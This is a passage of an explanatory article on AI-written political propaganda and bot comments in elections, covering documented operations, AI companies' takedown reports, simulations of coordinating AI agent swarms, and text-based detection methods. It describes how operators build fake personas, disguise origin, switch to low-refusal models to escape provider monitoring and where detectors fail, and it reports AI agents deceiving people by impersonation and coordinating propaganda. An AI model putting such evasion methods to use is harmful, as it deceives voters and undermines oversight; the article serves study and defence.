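# AI-generated political propaganda and bot comments in elections: how they are detected and whether they change votes

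## What counts as AI propaganda and comment manipulation

AI-generated political propaganda is material made with artificial intelligence to shape political opinion. During elections, much of the concern is about replies to politicians' posts and comments on news articles, which look like the views of ordinary people. Some of the commenters may be software, while others may be employees using invented names or citizens who use a chatbot to write what they sincerely believe. When someone organises such material, usually in secret, to shape what the public believes or discusses, the effort is called an influence operation.

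Comments can cause the harm people fear even if each one is true. *Fake comments by real soldiers*, an article about scandals in South Korea by the digital rights group Access Now, argues that inflated numbers of supporters give people a false impression of what the public thinks. A comment section works as a crude opinion poll that someone with enough accounts can answer many times.

### Who or what is behind an account

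A bot is a social media account where software does some or all of the posting. Many bots are harmless, such as those that post earthquake warnings or a newspaper's headlines. Many are only partly automated. A person may write the posts and use software to schedule them, or use software to like posts but answer replies personally.

Paid human commenters write the kind of posts that readers often attribute to bots. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* calls these commenters "trolls" and stresses that they are real people. Governments have employed them at home as well as abroad. The Illinois News Bureau reported that South Korea's intelligence service used paid agents to run fake accounts during a South Korean presidential election. Such commenters usually post through a fake persona, an invented identity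 with a name, a photograph and some everyday interests. The operator maintains the persona over time so that its occasional political posts seem to come from a particular person.

An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it, whether a person or software does the posting. A bot that is open about who runs it, like the earthquake account, is not inauthentic. Astroturfing means faking support from many ordinary people. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and is a pun on "grassroots".

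Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means several inauthentic accounts working together while hiding their coordination. The phrase comes from Facebook, which in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) described groups of accounts and pages that work together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing. Facebook said it acts on how these groups behave, not what they say. A takedown under this policy therefore doesn't show whether the posts were true or whether AI wrote them.

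The company, now called Meta, has since changed its definition. Under an earlier version of its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, a network counted only if its operators primarily sought to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition and now looks for false identities at the centre of the operation and for operators who use adversarial methods to escape detection or seem authentic. Anyone comparing takedowns across years has to allow for such changes. Meta reports having taken down more than 200 networks since 2017, but that total includes cyber espionage, coordinated harassment and abuse of its complaints system as well as covert influence operations.

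### Automated, machine-written, coordinated

Public argument about "bots" tends to run three questions together. Is the account automated? Is the text machine-written? Are the accounts secretly coordinated?

Take a voter who opens one account under an invented name, asks a chatbot for a paragraph attacking a candidate, and pastes the result under a news story. The text is machine-written. The account is not automated, since a person did the posting, and there is nobody for it to coordinate with. A detector that looks for software-like timing would rightly pass this account, while one that looks for machine-written style might rightly flag it, and the two results would not contradict each other. Other combinations are just as possible:

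| Case | Automated account? | Machine-written text? | Secret coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person pastes chatbot text under a false name | No | Yes | No |
| Paid staff write by hand as invented citizens | No | No | Yes |
| Software votes on comments that real readers wrote | Yes | No | Yes |
| A newspaper's labelled account posts its headlines | Yes | No | No |
| Software posts a language model's comments from many fake accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

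Mixing up the columns leads to both false accusations and missed operations. Chatbot phrasing is some evidence of how a text was written, but it doesn't identify the sender, since people also use these tools to tidy their grammar or write in a second language. A hundred accounts posting the same slogan within an hour may be a campaign's real volunteers, openly working from a shared message.

### From paid commenters to language models

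The best-known operation of 2016 relied largely on human labour. It was run by the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the company worked at the Kremlin's direction to harm Hillary Clinton's candidacy and support Donald Trump's. In 2015 it had an estimated 400 employees working 12-hour shifts. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, said the quota for a single shift was five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Another former employee recalled writing about cakes and favourite music and occasionally adding a political line.

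The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, from 2018, alleges that the agency used stolen or fictitious American identities for its American work and that its staff posed as grassroots activists. More than 80 employees were on that project by July 2016. The Committee put the agency's output at over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Twitter also disclosed in January 2018 that more than 50,000 Russia-linked automated accounts had tweeted about the election. That figure covers Russia-linked automation in general and is not a count of the agency's trolls, though some people cite it as one.

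South Korea's "Druking" case involved deceptive voting on real comments. Druking was the screen name of Kim Dong-won, a popular blogger who secretly ran a company that manipulated political discussion. Most South Koreans who read news online do so through portal sites such as Naver and Daum, where readers vote each other's comments up or down. The top-rated comments appear right below the article and reach a large audience, as Jeong, Kang and Moon explain in *Identifying and Quantifying Coordinated Manipulation of Upvotes and Downvotes*. Anyone who controls the ranking therefore has considerable influence over which opinions readers see first.

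Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Disinformation Spillover*, reconstructed one day of the operation from law-enforcement documents that identified the accounts and from the portal's own logs. On this portal a comment's rank depended on its upvotes minus its downvotes, and each account could vote once per comment. Druking's team had got hold of thousands of legitimately created accounts, and it used a program called KingCrab to vote with them. An article that appeared on the morning of 17 January 2018 drew 39,827 comments within 24 hours. None came from Druking's accounts. Instead some 2,300 of those accounts voted about 1.2 million times to reorder what real readers had written. (This strains the usual definition of a bot, since the accounts posted nothing, but software ran everything they did.)

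Among the 3,775 comments that ranked in the top 1,000 at some point, the team cast about 32% of the upvotes and 21% of the downvotes. That is roughly 278,000 votes, far short of 1.2 million; votes on comments that never ranked so high may make up the difference. Six comments that the team had promoted ended in the top ten, along with four that it had tried to bury, because ordinary readers liked them too much. The manipulation was large enough to change the order of the leading comments, but it did not give Druking control of the page.

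Prosecutors alleged that the whole operation was far bigger, with about 88.4 million clicks on some 1.19 million comments between December 2016 and April 2018, according to Asia Economy's *'Druking Comment Manipulation' Kim Kyung-soo... Supreme Court Verdict on the 21st*. That period includes the May 2017 presidential election, which Moon Jae-in won, and prosecutors said the aim was to help him win. By 2018 the team had turned against the government, so the day that Lee and colleagues measured was part of a different campaign from the one that made the case famous.

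Druking received a three-year sentence. In July 2021 the Supreme Court also upheld a two-year prison sentence for Kim Kyung-soo, a provincial governor and ally of Moon, as an accomplice, although he had denied even knowing that KingCrab existed (Oh and Cho, *'Moon Bokshim' Kim Kyung-soo sentenced to 2 years in prison confirmed*). The offence was obstruction of business by computer. Access Now had pointed out that police arrested Druking for interfering with Naver's business because no South Korean law punished fake accounts or comment bots as such. The courts established that the manipulation took place and who took part, but they did not have to decide whether it won Moon any votes.

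The third step came with the large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write and converse. ChatGPT, an LLM chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of 2022, made the technology widely known. The Internet Research Agency had paid its commenters roughly $700 to $1,000 a month and penalised those who recycled old posts. An LLM produces new wording for every comment at a tiny fraction of that cost. In 2023 researchers began to find networks of fake accounts that posted ChatGPT's text, and in 2024 OpenAI began to publish reports on influence operations it had caught using its models. An operation still needs accounts and readers, which cheap text does not supply by itself.

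Covert accounts differ from the AI advertising that campaigns run under their own names. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee answered Joe Biden's re-election announcement with a video made of AI-generated images, and labelled it as such. Viewers knew who had sent it and could discount it accordingly. An open advertisement can still mislead through false content, such as a fabricated scene, while a covert account misleads people about who is speaking. Advertisements can also be covert. The Internet Research Agency bought nearly 3,400 of them on Facebook and Instagram while posing as American.

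### Four terms for judging a detector

Any estimate of the share of election commenters who are bots depends on a detector, which can be a program or a person with a checklist. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that the detector labels correctly. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all bots or fake accounts that the detector finds. Specificity is the share of genuine accounts that the detector leaves unflagged. The base rate is the true share of bots or fake accounts in the population being studied.

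A detector that flags only the most blatant accounts may have excellent precision but miss most of an operation. Loosening it usually raises recall but also wrongly flags more real people. Precision also depends on the base rate. When fakes are rare, a small error rate among the many genuine accounts can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

To measure any of this, researchers need a set of accounts whose true nature is already known, and such sets are scarce. JungHwan Yang, who studied the South Korean intelligence service's accounts, told the Illinois News Bureau that many people want to do this research but "don't have the ground truth". The Druking case is also valuable largely because Lee and colleagues knew which accounts belonged to the operation.

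### What an operation might achieve

Even when a detector correctly identifies an operation, the operation may have had almost no effect, or a different effect from the one its organisers wanted.

People have to see propaganda before it can influence them. Reach is the number of real people who saw a piece of content. It can differ from the displayed view count, and even more from the volume of posting. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on bots which found that automation reliably produces high volume but not necessarily high reach. The Internet Research Agency's 10.4 million tweets show how much it posted, but little about how many people it reached.

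An operation may also change what people discuss without persuading anyone. Lee and colleagues found that the manipulated comment rankings increased users' attention to political news, and within it to the keywords and sentiment that Druking's team favoured. An operation may also lead people to stop talking. *Fake thumbs in play* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses logs from 1,389 fake accounts and 45,769 ordinary users in a proven South Korean case to study how such manipulation can dampen people's willingness to express opinions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence cites a similar observation from Finland, where the public broadcaster concluded in 2015 that many Finns had left online discussions because of trolling.

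Changing views means shifting what someone thinks of a candidate or policy, which is what most people mean when they call propaganda effective. But a voter can come to like a candidate a little less and still vote for them, so effects on behaviour need separate evidence. An operation might change behaviour by persuading people to vote for the other side or to stay at home. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that it had not alleged in its 2018 indictment that the Russian activity altered the election's outcome. The charges concerned fraud and identity theft, so prosecutors did not need to prove an effect on votes, and some readers were wrong to take the statement as a finding that the activity had no effect.

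Finally, an operation may lower trust in the news, elections or other citizens. According to the indictment, the Russian defendants' stated goal included spreading distrust of the candidates and the political system in general. The Committee cites Jakub Kalensky, a former European Union official who worked against Russian disinformation, as saying that the purpose is to make people feel there are too many versions of events for anyone to know the truth. Comments that convince nobody can still serve that purpose, and so can publicity about them. The Committee warned that fear of such campaigns can damage a society whether or not the foreign capability exists. Exaggerating the number of bots in an election debate adds to that fear.

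## How an automated comment operation works

The operator of an automated comment operation has to obtain accounts, make them look like they belong to real people, choose posts to reply to, produce the replies and publish them. Many operators also add likes or views. These activities leave traces, but nobody sees all of them. A social media company can check login records and account creation dates, while an AI company can read what its users asked a model to write. Outside researchers usually have only the public posts and profiles.

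In *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), the Clemson University researchers Linvill and Warren described a network of at least 686 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that used language models to write replies about the 2024 US election. The network first posted on 23 January 2024 and had produced over 130,000 posts by late September, or about 190 per account. Linvill and Warren don't explain how they first found it. Much of their evidence about how it worked comes from the posts, some of which contained text that the operators almost certainly didn't mean to publish.

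### Accounts and personas

An operator can register new accounts or obtain existing ones. The registration dates of new accounts may cluster. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X that promoted about 70 fake news sites. Most of the accounts dated from June and July 2025, around the time the operator set up the sites.

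The Clemson network grew at a steady rate, so a search for a sudden burst of registrations could have missed it. Its accounts had only 23.8 followers on average, most of whom seemed to be fake too. Neither registration timing nor a low follower count proves much about a single account, since many real people join a platform during an election and never attract followers. Registration dates would also have revealed little about the Druking operation, which used thousands of legitimately created accounts.

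The next step is to create personas. Every account in the Clemson network had a European-sounding first name and surname. Only a minority had a biography, typically a few words about faith or family. The profile pictures included cartoon characters, Donald Trump, Christian symbols and soldiers. Many banner images matched the profile pictures so well that Linvill and Warren concluded that a person had made at least some of the design choices. A few accounts had the blue check mark of a paying subscriber, so the badge did not guarantee that an account belonged to a real person.

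Many genuine conservatives have profiles like these, so the evidence comes from repetition across hundreds of accounts or from inconsistent identities. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They wrote their ChatGPT prompts in Simplified Chinese and got replies in both English and Chinese. OpenAI could see these prompts, which were not visible to readers of the finished comments.

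### Choosing whom to answer

The Clemson network posted only replies. An account with two dozen followers, most of them fake, may reach no one with its own posts, but a reply under a senator's post is visible to the senator's readers.

Most of the network's political replies were about the presidential race. They supported Trump and attacked Joe Biden, then Kamala Harris and her running mate Tim Walz. Output stayed fairly low until just before the Biden–Trump debate in late June, then exceeded 1,000 replies on the race on several days. The network also attacked Democratic senators Bob Casey, Jon Tester and Sherrod Brown, but only for short periods in May and June, and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin for most of the campaign. It took sides in two Republican primaries, with over 1,200 posts about an Ohio Senate race and over 2,800 about an Arizona House race.

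Software can find such posts by watching a list of politicians' accounts or by searching for keywords. Linvill and Warren don't establish which method the network used. Its targets fit a mix of the two, since it replied directly to politicians but also commented on subjects such as North Carolina's voter identification law and a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics. A fraud network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also chose targets by topic, approaching American men in medical professions by replying to their posts about golf.

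The choice of targets can reveal a network. Few voters would care about all of an Ohio primary, an Arizona primary and a North Carolina voting law, and it would be much more unusual for hundreds of accounts to take up and drop such subjects together. The Clemson accounts, for example, discussed the North Carolina law in three periods, with weeks between them. A campaign's real volunteers can produce the same pattern, so detection still requires finding out who runs the accounts.

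Many of the replies were about football, hockey, basketball and baseball rather than politics, and Linvill and Warren think these were camouflage. Anyone who checked an account's recent posts would have found an apparent sports fan who sometimes talked about politics. The Internet Research Agency's staff had also mixed politics with everyday subjects.

### Writing and posting the replies

Judging from the leaked text, the Clemson network's program gave a language model the original post, along with instructions on which side to take and what to leave out. Sometimes the model added a note saying it had followed the instructions, and the program published that too. One reply about immigration ended with a note that it did not mention Israel, as instructed. Another, about a baseball player, had a note saying it avoided gambling and stayed within the character limit.

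The leaks also help to identify the models. On 7 May 2024, one account replied to Senator Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. Linvill and Warren infer that the network started with OpenAI's technology, which is plausible, although models trained on ChatGPT's output sometimes produce the same description. The evidence is better for Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests, which the network adopted in June. Its output often included its name. Some posts also referred to saving kittens, which are mentioned in a standing instruction that Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published for the model.

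The researchers were lucky that the program published these leaks. A better-made program would not have, and the remaining replies would have been harder to detect, because a model that responds to each post separately rarely repeats itself word for word.

An AI company can look for patterns in the requests it receives. OpenAI's *Corrupt Comment* (2024) describes a small operation that generated comments through the company's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Fake accounts posted the comments on X, mostly to criticise members of the anti-corruption foundation that Alexei Navalny founded in Russia. In Kenya, according to Anthropic, an operator requested political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and asked for them to look spontaneous. The operator used the same method to advertise retail brands.

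Language used to help expose foreign operators, but AI has made that clue less dependable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT to promote a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute, partly by replying to real users on the newsletter site Substack. They told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. But the institute's website, which OpenAI's models had not written, included an article that referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light.

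Posting behaviour can also expose an operation. The Clemson accounts argued with strangers all day but never responded to replies, which is unusual for a person. Timing can connect accounts that seem unrelated. In the June 2026 case, OpenAI found that accounts from two apparently separate campaigns had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The accounts were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Any one of these facts could be a coincidence, but together they suggested a single operation.

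### Boosting, and what the Clemson network achieved

Operators can make posts and accounts look popular by faking comments and views. KPBS (2025) reported that a Chinese operation, which OpenAI called "Sneer Review", used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments under them. Anthropic found that an Istanbul technology company had used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them, and a company selling such a service has reason to exaggerate.

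A detector can look for accounts that keep liking and reposting one another, or for posts with many views but few responses from outside the group. Platforms can do this more easily than researchers because they often have records of who viewed or liked what.

The Clemson network shows little sign of large-scale boosting. By mid-September its posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 posts. A typical post had several dozen views. If the average was 30, which is only a guess, the network would have had around four million views. The number of people reached would be smaller, since one reader may have scrolled past dozens of these replies.

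Linvill and Warren compare the replies to yard signs, which people notice in passing and which make a candidate seem to have support. The operators seem to have wanted that effect, but the researchers did not test whether the replies produced it. Both candidates the network supported in the Republican primaries lost, which is weak evidence either way because nobody knows what their vote would have been without the replies.

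No one knows who ran the operation. The researchers thought a lone enthusiast was highly unlikely, given the number of accounts and the technical skill involved. The choice of targets did not look to them like the work of a foreign state. They thought a domestic campaign was possible and perhaps likely.

### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both report on influence operations that used their models. Unlike Linvill and Warren, the companies can watch an operation being planned and written, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't track the material once it is published and then has to rely on public posts and other investigators.

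To rate how far an operation spread, both companies use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. "Breakout" means that material gets beyond the operation's own accounts and real people pick it up. The scale has six categories:

| Category | What it takes | Example from the 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | The Kenyan tweets; a Chinese campaign about technology and tariffs |
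| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or breakout on just one | The Malaysian platform |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some breakout | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Material crosses into other media, such as radio or news outlets | Russian-directed radio content in the Central African Republic |
| 5 | A prominent person amplifies or responds to it | A Russian operation in Latin America |
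| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these operations |

The scale measures spread, so a high rating doesn't mean anyone changed their mind. Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to apply it a little differently, so their ratings are only roughly comparable. Anthropic put an automated fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI describes Category 3 as requiring some indication of breakout.

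OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a group of Iranian operators who tried both comments and articles. They generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. They also used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). An outlet's followers don't necessarily read a particular article, but the operators clearly got further by placing articles in outlets that already had an audience than by commenting.

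The Russian operation in the same report was the first that OpenAI had rated Category 5. Its operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to the resulting news. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, so the most successful operation that OpenAI has exposed is poor evidence that machine-written comments are effective.

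Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Most of the material that Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. This is evidence against the idea that access to a language model is enough to reach the public, but it has two limitations. The companies shut some of these operations down before they had time to build an audience, which partly explains their failure. The reports also cover only people who used these companies' models and got caught. After the Clemson network switched to Dolphin, OpenAI could no longer detect it from its requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages, in which case a single company sees only part of the operation.

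### From reply bots to swarms

The Clemson program wrote a reply and moved on. Some researchers expect its successors to hold conversations, learn from the results and organise themselves. The best-known statement of this worry is a policy article in the journal *Science* from January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. It concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with some independence. In the article's definition, a malicious swarm is a set of such agents that:

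- keep persistent identities and memories;
- work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
- need little human oversight;
- can operate across platforms.

A swarm of AI agents could map the communities on a platform and join them using personas that fit each one. It could test many versions of a message, spread the most successful, and stay for months or years. The central fear is false consensus. People take cues from what others seem to believe, but a crowd's judgement is informative only if its members formed their views separately. A thousand agents under one controller would look like a thousand people with separate opinions. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, media and governments behave. They think a related tactic is already in use, in which propagandists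 flood the web with material that AI companies may then absorb into their training data.

A simulation at the University of Southern California tested whether AI agents could coordinate a propaganda campaign on their own. Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and their co-authors built an imitation of X with 50 agents, according to the university's account, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). Ten agents were influence operators who had to promote a fictitious candidate and spread a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In one condition the operators knew only the goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they held regular strategy sessions and voted on a plan.

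Operators that knew only who their teammates were amplified one another, settled on the same talking points and reused whatever had done well, almost as much as those that planned together. A larger version of the experiment, with 500 agents, gave consistent results. Investigators might therefore find no central schedule or shared script, even where the accounts clearly act as a team.

The agents acted "without human direction" only in their choice of tactics, since the researchers chose the goal and assigned the team. The ordinary users were also AI, so the coordination result doesn't show how real voters would react or whether a real platform would have removed the accounts. Luceri said the experiment showed that such campaigns are already technically possible, which is a fair reading, but the experiment did not identify a real campaign.

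By September 2026, the closest match to the definition among Anthropic's cases was an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operation used a shared AI agent with long-term memory files, so the agent could keep producing material without someone directing every session. Operators had it read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, then imitate him and hold live conversations with his contacts. The operation also coordinated the posting schedules of Instagram accounts. It therefore had memory, coordination, several platforms and some adaptation to human responses. But its oversight was far from minimal, because a committee approved content and managers reviewed it, and Anthropic rated the operation Category 2. Anthropic's report documents no swarm that ran itself and improved its messages by measuring the public's reaction.

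To catch such an operation, Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for coordination that would be statistically unlikely among people acting independently. The USC team also recommends looking at how accounts behave together, because unusual patterns of sharing and mutual support may remain visible even when each post looks natural. However, genuine grassroots movements also come in sudden bursts, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to learn to imitate these movements. The researchers therefore aim to make manipulation riskier and more expensive, but don't expect to stop it altogether.

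As the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 approached, forecasts were more alarming than the documented cases. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in mid-October that foreign influence campaigns aimed at American voters were already under way. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, said his real concern was how easily agents could now run a campaign from the first research to distribution. Officials feared that foreign governments would use AI to plan large-scale propaganda against the midterms, but it was not clear that any were doing so.

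## Finding bots by their words: keywords, repeated text and machine-written style

Outside researchers often start with a comment's text because it is public. They can search for telltale phrases, compare comments with one another, or test whether the writing looks like a language model's.

### Searching for telltale phrases

In a keyword search, software finds every post in a collection that contains a listed word, hashtag or phrase, and researchers then check the accounts behind the matches. Early bot hunters looked for particular keywords, repetitive posts and links to a handful of sources, as Ferrara (2023) recounts in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*. These rules failed once operators varied what their bots posted, and they also flagged real people who posted like bots.

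In an election, the keyword list might contain slogans that a suspected operation is spreading. A search for these slogans will also return posts by the candidate's sincere supporters and by opponents who quote a slogan to mock it. It will miss the same message in new wording or another language.

Chatbots added a more distinctive kind of phrase, the stock refusal in which the chatbot describes itself as an AI. Chatbots often reply this way when a request breaks their developer's rules, and a bot program that publishes whatever the chatbot returns will publish the refusal too.

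Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, used this mistake to find a network on Twitter. They searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" in posts from 1 October 2022 to 23 April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Of 100 accounts they checked by hand, about 76 seemed to belong to people who were posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output and the other 24 were probably bots, so the phrase alone would have had a precision of only about 24%.

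During this check, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites. The sites posed as news outlets, republished articles from real ones and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three were registered within two days in February 2023. The researchers kept the 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to any of the sites and named the network "fox8" after one of them. The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so it was not an election operation, but its accounts used ChatGPT to write posts and replies, much as a political network might.

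The website filter made the sample more reliable but also smaller. If 24% of all 9,112 accounts were bots, the search had found roughly 2,200, and the filter dropped about half of them. (With only 100 accounts checked, that estimate is very rough.)

Standard detectors did badly on the network. Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and connections, caught almost none of the bots at a threshold of 2.5. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, gave the tweets almost no chance of being machine-written, even those whose text revealed that a language model had written them. OpenAI's own classifier gave high scores to the tweets that revealed this, but its scores for the rest ranged from very low to very high.

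Yang and Menczer then averaged the OpenAI classifier's scores over each account's tweets. This worked fairly well on a test set with equal numbers of fox8 bots and genuine accounts, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84. But when they applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 (41%). They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60 out of 100, above the threshold of 52.7. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier because it was unreliable, as Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*.

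Searching for refusals catches only careless operators. The fox8 accounts had posted about 150 tweets each on average, and the researchers found 1,205 self-revealing tweets, or about one per account. An operator could avoid posting such tweets by reading the output before publishing it, or by using a model that rarely refuses, such as Dolphin, which the Clemson network adopted.

The method also gives a distorted picture of the bots it catches. About 81% of the self-revealing tweets came from requests for harmful or hateful content. Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that the network mostly posted such content, because harmless requests rarely lead to a refusal.

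This bias carries over into later research because the fox8 accounts became a standard test for new detectors. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report accuracy of up to 98.46% on two datasets, one of which contains the fox8 accounts. But as Trokhymovych and colleagues point out, these bots were relatively easy to spot because they had revealed that they were bots, and they used an early generation of models. The genuine accounts are also a poor match for the bots. Their tweets date from years before ChatGPT, and the bots mostly discuss cryptocurrency, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the period or the topic.

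### Measuring repeated text

Near-duplicate detection needs no list of phrases. Software takes a batch of comments, compares them in pairs and returns the pairs that are unusually alike. A common measure is Jaccard similarity. The program puts each comment in lower case, removes the punctuation and cuts the text into overlapping sequences of, say, two words. It then divides the number of sequences that the two comments share by the number of different sequences that occur in either:

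J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comments with exactly the same sequences score 1, and comments with none in common score 0.

Suppose one account posts "The mayor voted to close our village library" and another posts "The mayor voted to close our local library". Each comment contains seven word pairs, and they share five: "the mayor", "mayor voted", "voted to", "to close" and "close our". The two comments contain nine different pairs in total, so their similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. Changing one word in eight lowers the score a lot because that word belongs to two pairs. The table compares the first comment with this one and two others.

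| Compared with "The mayor voted to close our village library" | Shared word pairs | Similarity by word pairs | Similarity by single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor voted to close our local library | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Thanks to her, the village is losing its library | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0.31 |
| The mayor voted to save our village library | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The paraphrase in the second row makes the same complaint but scores zero on word pairs. The comment in the third row says the opposite but scores as high as the near copy. Comparing word pairs makes it easy to find copied slogans, but not a language model's varied replies.

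To find paraphrases, researchers can compare sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

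For the two-number lists (2, 1) and (1, 2), the top of the fraction is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and the bottom is √5 × √5 = 5, so the similarity is 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Trokhymovych and colleagues used this measure to find the five past discussions that most resembled a given one.

Embeddings would probably match the two complaints about the library. But hundreds of sincere readers may make the same complaint under a news story about the closure. A sensible similarity threshold depends on how alike ordinary comments on the subject are, because a low threshold flags people who merely agree and a high one finds little beyond near copies. Embeddings can also give a high similarity score to comments that take opposite sides, since both are about the same library.

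The number of comparisons also grows quickly. The article that Druking's team manipulated drew 39,827 comments in a day, or about 793 million pairs to compare. Large systems therefore use shortcuts to pick out likely matches before comparing them in full. Comparing text would not have caught Druking's accounts on that article, because they only voted.

Even an exact match can have an innocent explanation, because people paste petition texts and quote the article they are discussing. Repeated matches between the same accounts are better evidence, and researchers can use them to build networks of accounts that may be coordinated.

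### Testing for machine-written style

Other detectors score one text at a time for how machine-like it is. Some measure how predictable the text is. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. These detectors run a model over the finished text and record how probable each token was. Machine-written text tends to use more probable tokens than human writing does.

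Perplexity is a common measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. If every token in a text had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, and at one in fifty it would be 50. Low perplexity counts as a sign of machine writing, but it is a crude one on its own because a recipe or a weather report is predictable whoever writes it.

Newer methods therefore compare a text's predictability with what one would expect in that context. One of them is Fast-DetectGPT. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, give its score as:

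d = Σ(ℓₜ − μₜ) / √(Σνₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the logarithm of the probability of the token at position t, μₜ is the average value expected if a reference model had chosen the token, and νₜ is the variance around that average. A high score suggests machine writing. Another method, Binoculars, divides the text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. A low ratio suggests machine writing.

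The formula for Fast-DetectGPT also shows why short comments are hard to classify. As a text gets longer, the top of the fraction grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the bottom grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine-written token scores a fifth of a standard deviation higher than a human one on average. A 20-word comment has about 25 tokens, so the gap between typical human and machine scores is 0.2 × √25, or one standard deviation. A detector set to wrongly flag 5% of human comments would then catch only about 26% of the machine-written ones. With 400 tokens, or about 300 words, the gap would be four standard deviations and the detector would catch about 99%.

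Developers train a classifier by giving it many texts labelled as human-written or machine-written, and it learns whatever patterns separate the two groups. These may include subtle features of style, but also accidents of how the examples were collected. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new text is machine-written.

Companies that sell detectors generally set a minimum text length. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) lists 80 words for QuillBot, 350 characters for Copyleaks and 250 characters for GPTZero. A 20-word comment, at around 120 characters, is too short for all three. The best tools can do well on longer texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays applicants submitted before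 ChatGPT existed.

### Results on short social media posts

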